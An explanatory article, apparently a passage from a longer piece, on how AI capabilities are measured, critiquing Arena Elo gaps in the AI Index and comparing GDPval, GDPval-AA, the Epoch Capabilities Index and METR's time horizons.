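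Solved games are also an exception to the claim that contests never saturate. Two perfect players at Four in a Row would each win when they moved first, and two perfect checkers players would draw every game, so the players in each pair would end up with equal ratings. The leading models don't seem to play Four in a Row perfectly yet. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 87 points, which gives Argon an expected score of 38%. A perfect player would score at least 50% if both moved first equally often.

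Chess is unsolved, but published tables give the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. Evaluators could use them to measure how often a model converts winning endgames. For positions with more pieces, a strong engine provides a good but imperfect standard. Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish to classify moves and found that o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at the low reasoning setting and 4.2% at medium. Those percentages still depend on the engine's settings and on the positions that arise.

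## The AI Index and GDPval: reading progress from relative scores

GPT-5.5's rating on Game Arena fell within months, probably in large part because its opponents and schedule changed. Annual reports on AI have the same problem over longer periods because they use ratings to compare models released years apart. For example, the AI Index, a prominent yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has chapters on technical performance that use Arena scores, which come from users' votes, to show how far apart the leading models are.

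### Arena scores in the AI Index

In early 2024, the top model's Arena score was 11.9% higher than the tenth model's, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A year later the difference was 5.4%. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.26% to 1.70% over roughly the same period.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* extends these comparisons to March 2026 and concludes that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". The table's last column applies the Elo formula to each gap.

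| Comparison | Date | Gap in points | Published percentage | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2025 report | February 2025 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| US and China, 2026 report | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US and China, 2026 report | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed and open weights, 2026 report | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed and open weights, 2026 report | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
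| Closed and open weights, 2026 report | March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% and 3.4% | 57% |

The first two rows describe the same month. In the 2025 report, a Google model leads DeepSeek's by 1385 to 1362. In the 2026 report, OpenAI's o1 leads DeepSeek-R1 by 1405 to 1400. The later report uses scores with style control, which the earlier one doesn't mention. Style control and Arena's other revisions probably account for much of the difference.

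The American lead was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025, whichever report's figure is used for the earlier date. Fortune (2026) reported that China had "nearly closed its gap", which is fair if the comparison starts in May 2023, when the lead was more than 300 points. But nearly all of that narrowing had happened by early 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the gap has fluctuated since then, so two dates aren't enough to establish a trend in either direction.

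The best models from the top four companies spanned 97 points in the 2025 report and 22 in the 2026 report. Most of this apparent convergence came from xAI catching up. In the 2025 report, the top three companies already spanned only 23 points, and xAI was another 74 behind.

### Percentages of an arbitrary number

The percentage gap between two Arena ratings depends on where the scale starts. Suppose two models have ratings of 1400 and 1330. The 70-point gap is 5% of the higher rating. If Arena subtracted 1000 from every rating, the models would have 400 and 330, and the gap would be 17.5% of the higher rating. If it subtracted 1300, the gap would be 70%. The stronger model's expected score against the weaker one is 60% in all three cases.

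The percentage also depends on which score is the denominator. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of Claude Opus 4.6 over GLM-5, the best open-weight model, as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by Claude's score of 1503 gives the first figure, and dividing by GLM-5's 1454 gives the second. The figures are close only because both scores are so far from zero. If 1400 were subtracted from both scores, the same lead would be 48% or 91%.

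If all scores rise by the same amount, the gap in points stays the same but shrinks as a percentage of the lower score, which looks like convergence. The 174-point lead of May 2023 was 15.2% of the lower score. If the leader had 1503 points, the same lead would be 13.1%.

News coverage makes these figures easier to misread. Scientific American (2025) reported that the top model scored about 12% higher than the tenth in early 2024 but only 5% higher a year later. The arithmetic is right, but a reader could easily conclude that the top model had been 12% better. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% gap in Arena scores with earlier gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on "major benchmarks". The earlier gaps measure differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so the comparison mixes two units. Stanford HAI reported that gaps on the same kind of test had fallen to between 0.3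 and 8.1 percentage points by the end of 2024.

A lead of 39 points means odds of about 1.25 to 1, so the leader's Bradley-Terry strength is 25% greater. That percentage stays the same when the zero point of the ratings moves. "25% stronger" and "2.7% higher" describe the same gap, but an expected score of 56% describes it more clearly than either.

### Why a gap might shrink

The gap between two models' Elo ratings can shrink because the weaker model has improved relative to the stronger one, because voters can't tell good answers apart, or because the prompts are so easy that both models answer them well.

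Suppose model A gives the better answer to 70% of demanding prompts and model B to the other 30%. On easy prompts their answers are equally good. Voters who don't notice a difference choose at random. If d is the share of demanding prompts and n is the chance that a voter notices which answer is better, then

A's expected score = 0.5 + 0.2 × d × n

| Demanding prompts | Chance of noticing | A's expected score | Rating gap |
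|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 147 |
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 70 |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 35 |

The gap falls from 147 points to 35, though neither model has changed. Real convergence could produce the same gap. If B improved until A won only 55% of demanding prompts, the gap would be 35 points even with perfect voters and no easy prompts.

Tests with known answers can help separate these explanations. Stanford HAI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with 91.2%. The best Chinese model on the list, Qwen3.5, scored 87.8%. On a test of using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 leads China's GLM-4.6 by 77.5% to 72.4%. These results support the view that the best American and Chinese models really are close, at least on these tasks.

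The top 15 models are within about 4 percentage points of each other on MMLU-Pro, but 21 points separate the top 15 on the tool test, so these scores don't show that models in general have converged. The comparison is rough because the two lists include different models. Scores near the top of an exam can also hide differences in reliability. For example, Qwen3.5 makes 38% more errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

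Arena's longer record suggests that easy prompts and inattentive voters do make the rating gaps between models smaller. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, has 1322 points on the scale used in the 2026 report. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1503, so its expected score against GPT-4 is only 74%. If a user asks for a synonym or a short email, an answer from 2023 may be good enough that voters have little reason to prefer one from a much more capable model. This would also explain why Arena's expert prompts separate models more sharply than its ordinary ones.

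Stanford HAI cites the research on private testing and treats Arena as a complement to other tests rather than an absolute measure of quality.

### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval tests how well models produce finished work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built them from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to draw up a touring band's stage plan, showing every microphone, loudspeaker and cable input.

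Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an online encyclopedia article. The headline score is

GDPval score = (model wins + ties) / all comparisons

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at about 47% to 48%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came second, and the older GPT-4o scored about 12%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were improving roughly linearly and approaching the experts' quality.

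Like Arena, GDPval uses head-to-head comparisons, but it compares every model with the same work by human professionals. A professional's stage plan, for example, doesn't change when a company releases a better model, so the release can't lower an older model's score. If the score rises from 12% to 48% with the same tasks and judging standards, the models' work has improved relative to that fixed human work.

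Because GDPval counts ties as successes, a score of 50% doesn't mean equal quality. If a model and a professional were equally good and 20% of comparisons ended in ties, the model would score 60%. A loss could mean that the model's work was useless or that it was excellent but slightly worse than the professional's, and a win could mean that the professional made a mistake. According to systems-analysis.ru, human experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, and with OpenAI's automated grader about 66% of the time.

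Once models win or tie almost every comparison, GDPval scores also can't show much further progress unless OpenAI finds harder tasks or better human work. Each task requires a single piece of work from complete instructions, while real jobs involve asking questions and revising drafts.

### GDPval-AA: comparing models with each other

Artificial Analysis scores models differently on GDPval's 220 public tasks. In its version, GDPval-AA, models get the same sandbox and tools, including a command line and web search, and up to 250 turns to finish each task. AI judges then compare two models' work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the current version, v2.1, turns those judgements into ratings.

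| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A professional's work | Other models' work |
| Judge | Human experts | One of three AI models, drawn for each comparison |
| Score | Share of wins and ties | Elo-style rating |
| Reference point | The professional's work | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1600 |

Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Their margins of error are 25 to 27 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is rated 1730. Opus 5.5 was released two months later, and its 136-point lead over Opus 5 implies that an accurate judge would prefer its work 69% of the time. That is good evidence of improvement, but the rating doesn't show whether a client could use the work.

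The words "an accurate judge" matter because v2.1 allows for mistakes in judging. It uses the Crowd-BT model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. In its standard form, if q is the chance that the judge correctly reports the better work and p is the chance that A's work is better, then

probability that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If judges pick A 80% of the time, an ordinary fit gives A a lead of 241 points. But if judges identify the true winner only 90% of the time (q), A must truly win 87.5% of comparisons (p), and its lead grows to 338 points. The same judgements can produce different gaps, depending on how reliable the evaluator thinks the judges are. Artificial Analysis reports that the change to v2.1 moved the ratings but left the order mostly the same.

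Earlier changes moved the ratings even more. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 on the original scale. In June 2026, it released version 2, which set human work at 1000, and announced new judges and a higher turn limit (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.5's rating fell to 1531, and Opus 4.8's fell 252 points to 1638 even though the model had not changed.

Setting human work at 1000 made the ratings look easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8's rating of 1638 implies that judges would prefer its work to a professional's about 97.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5's 1818 implies about 99%. In OpenAI's test nine months earlier, no model had reached 50%. Models improved in between, but the two tests also seem to give different results for the same model.

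GPT-5 at its high setting scored 1294 on the original GDPval-AA scale, 596 points below Opus 4.8. Subtracting the same gap from Opus 4.8's later rating puts GPT-5 at 1042. If all gaps shrank as much as the one between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, GPT-5 would be at about 1110. Both estimates put GPT-5 above the human professionals, but OpenAI's experts preferred the professionals' work in more than half of the comparisons. The AI judges may rate AI work more highly than human experts do, or GPT-5 may have done better with Artificial Analysis's tools. Having human experts judge a sample of the newer work would help settle this.

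Long chains of comparisons may also exaggerate rating gaps. On the original scale, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 946 points, which implies odds of about 230 to 1. OpenAI's results suggest a much smaller gap. If ties are ignored, scores of 12% and 47.5% against the same human work correspond to a gap of about 330 points, and GPT-5 scored below 47.5%. GPT-4o may have used the tools in GDPval-AA poorly, so part of the larger gap may be real. Even so, a 946-point lead is a poor guide to how much more useful GPT-5's work would be outside that test.

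Version 2.1 again uses an AI model as its reference point, so human work no longer has a fixed position on the scale. The ratings can still rank new models, but readers can no longer tell from a rating alone whether a model beats a professional.

Artificial Analysis also publishes results that come closer to answering that reader's question. GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents and credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%, which means it missed at least one criterion on about two thirds of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

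That score counts only the tasks on which a model meets every criterion. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. A model that independently met each criterion 92% of the time would meet all 13 on only about a third of the tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single benchmarks saturate, the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a formula much like Elo's:

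expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]))

C(m) is the model's capability, D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, and a(b) is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it. The fit finds the values that best match all the published scores. Benchmarks in effect take the place of opponents, and their difficulty stays fixed.

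Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one 160, and a is 0.1 for both.

| Model's capability | Expected score, easy benchmark | Expected score, hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

An evaluator can compare the first model's result on the easy benchmark with the third model's result on the hard one if other models have been tested on both. The index can therefore continue after an old benchmark saturates. When Epoch introduced it in 2025, it fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It needed two models because fixing only one would have set the zero point but not the size of a point.

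Like an Elo rating, the index gives each model a single number that depends on the mix of tasks. If few models have been run on both the old and new tests, errors in those results affect every comparison between generations. Adding benchmarks can also change the estimates for models that nobody has retested.

A model that has seen the test questions during training will look more capable than it is. If this happens more often with old benchmarks, they can also look easier than they are. A gain of 20 points also doesn't represent a fixed amount of useful work. In the table, moving from 130 to 150 raises the score by 46 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 22 on the hard one.

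### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit with a meaning outside AI. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a task, then tests how often a model succeeds at it. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, fits a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × [log2(h) − log2(t)]))

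Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Epoch index's, but uses human working time instead of a benchmark's estimated difficulty. A model's horizon doesn't depend on other AI models' results, so a new release can't change it.

In November 2026, METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

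A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. If b is 0.6, the same model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 5.4 hours and 95% of tasks that take them 54 minutes. A company that can check and repeat failed work may care most about the 27-hour figure, while one that can't may care about the 54-minute figure.

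Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A programmer who knows a codebase may finish in an hour what takes an equally skilled newcomer a day, so the horizon depends on who is timed. Long tasks are expensive to time, so evaluators have fewer of them, even though the best models need to be tested on them. A long, repetitive task can also be easier for a model than a short one that requires an insight it lacks.

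METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Progress may be slower in work where success is harder to define. Going from one hour in 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later would mean a doubling about every 4.2 months, but that calculation assumes an hour on the old tasks is equivalent to an hour on the new, harder ones.

### Do ratings measure yearly progress?

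Ratings record improvement if some old models stay in the pool or chains of shared opponents connect them to new ones. In the 2026 AI Index, the best Arena score rises from 1405 in February 2025 to 1503 in March 2026. The 98-point difference implies that users would prefer the newer leader's answers 64% of the time. An exam on which both models score 99% would show almost no difference between them.

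Critics of ratings can still object that 98 points is hard to translate into better work. Other measures from around the same period give very different impressions. According to Stanford HAI, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, rose by 30 percentage points in a year. Success on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from about 12% to 66.3%. At METR's latest doubling rate, a time horizon would grow about twelvefold in 13 months.

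These results are compatible, because a model can become able to do work that takes a person a full day and still give only a slightly better answer to a question about dinner. The Arena scores are useful for judging whether chatbot users will notice the upgrade. A 64% preference rate is of very little use for forecasting which jobs AI could soon take over, and METR's measure is much more relevant to that question.

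Ratings are least useful for finding failures that all models share. On ClockBench, the best model in the 2026 AI Index read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. If every model in a pool misread the same clocks, those errors would not change their ratings.

Absolute tests reveal these failures but can miss progress beyond what they measure, so neither kind of score can replace the other. The AI Index already publishes both in the same chapter. Its relative scores would be much harder to misread if the Index reported expected win rates instead of percentage gaps and recalculated earlier years whenever Arena changed its method.
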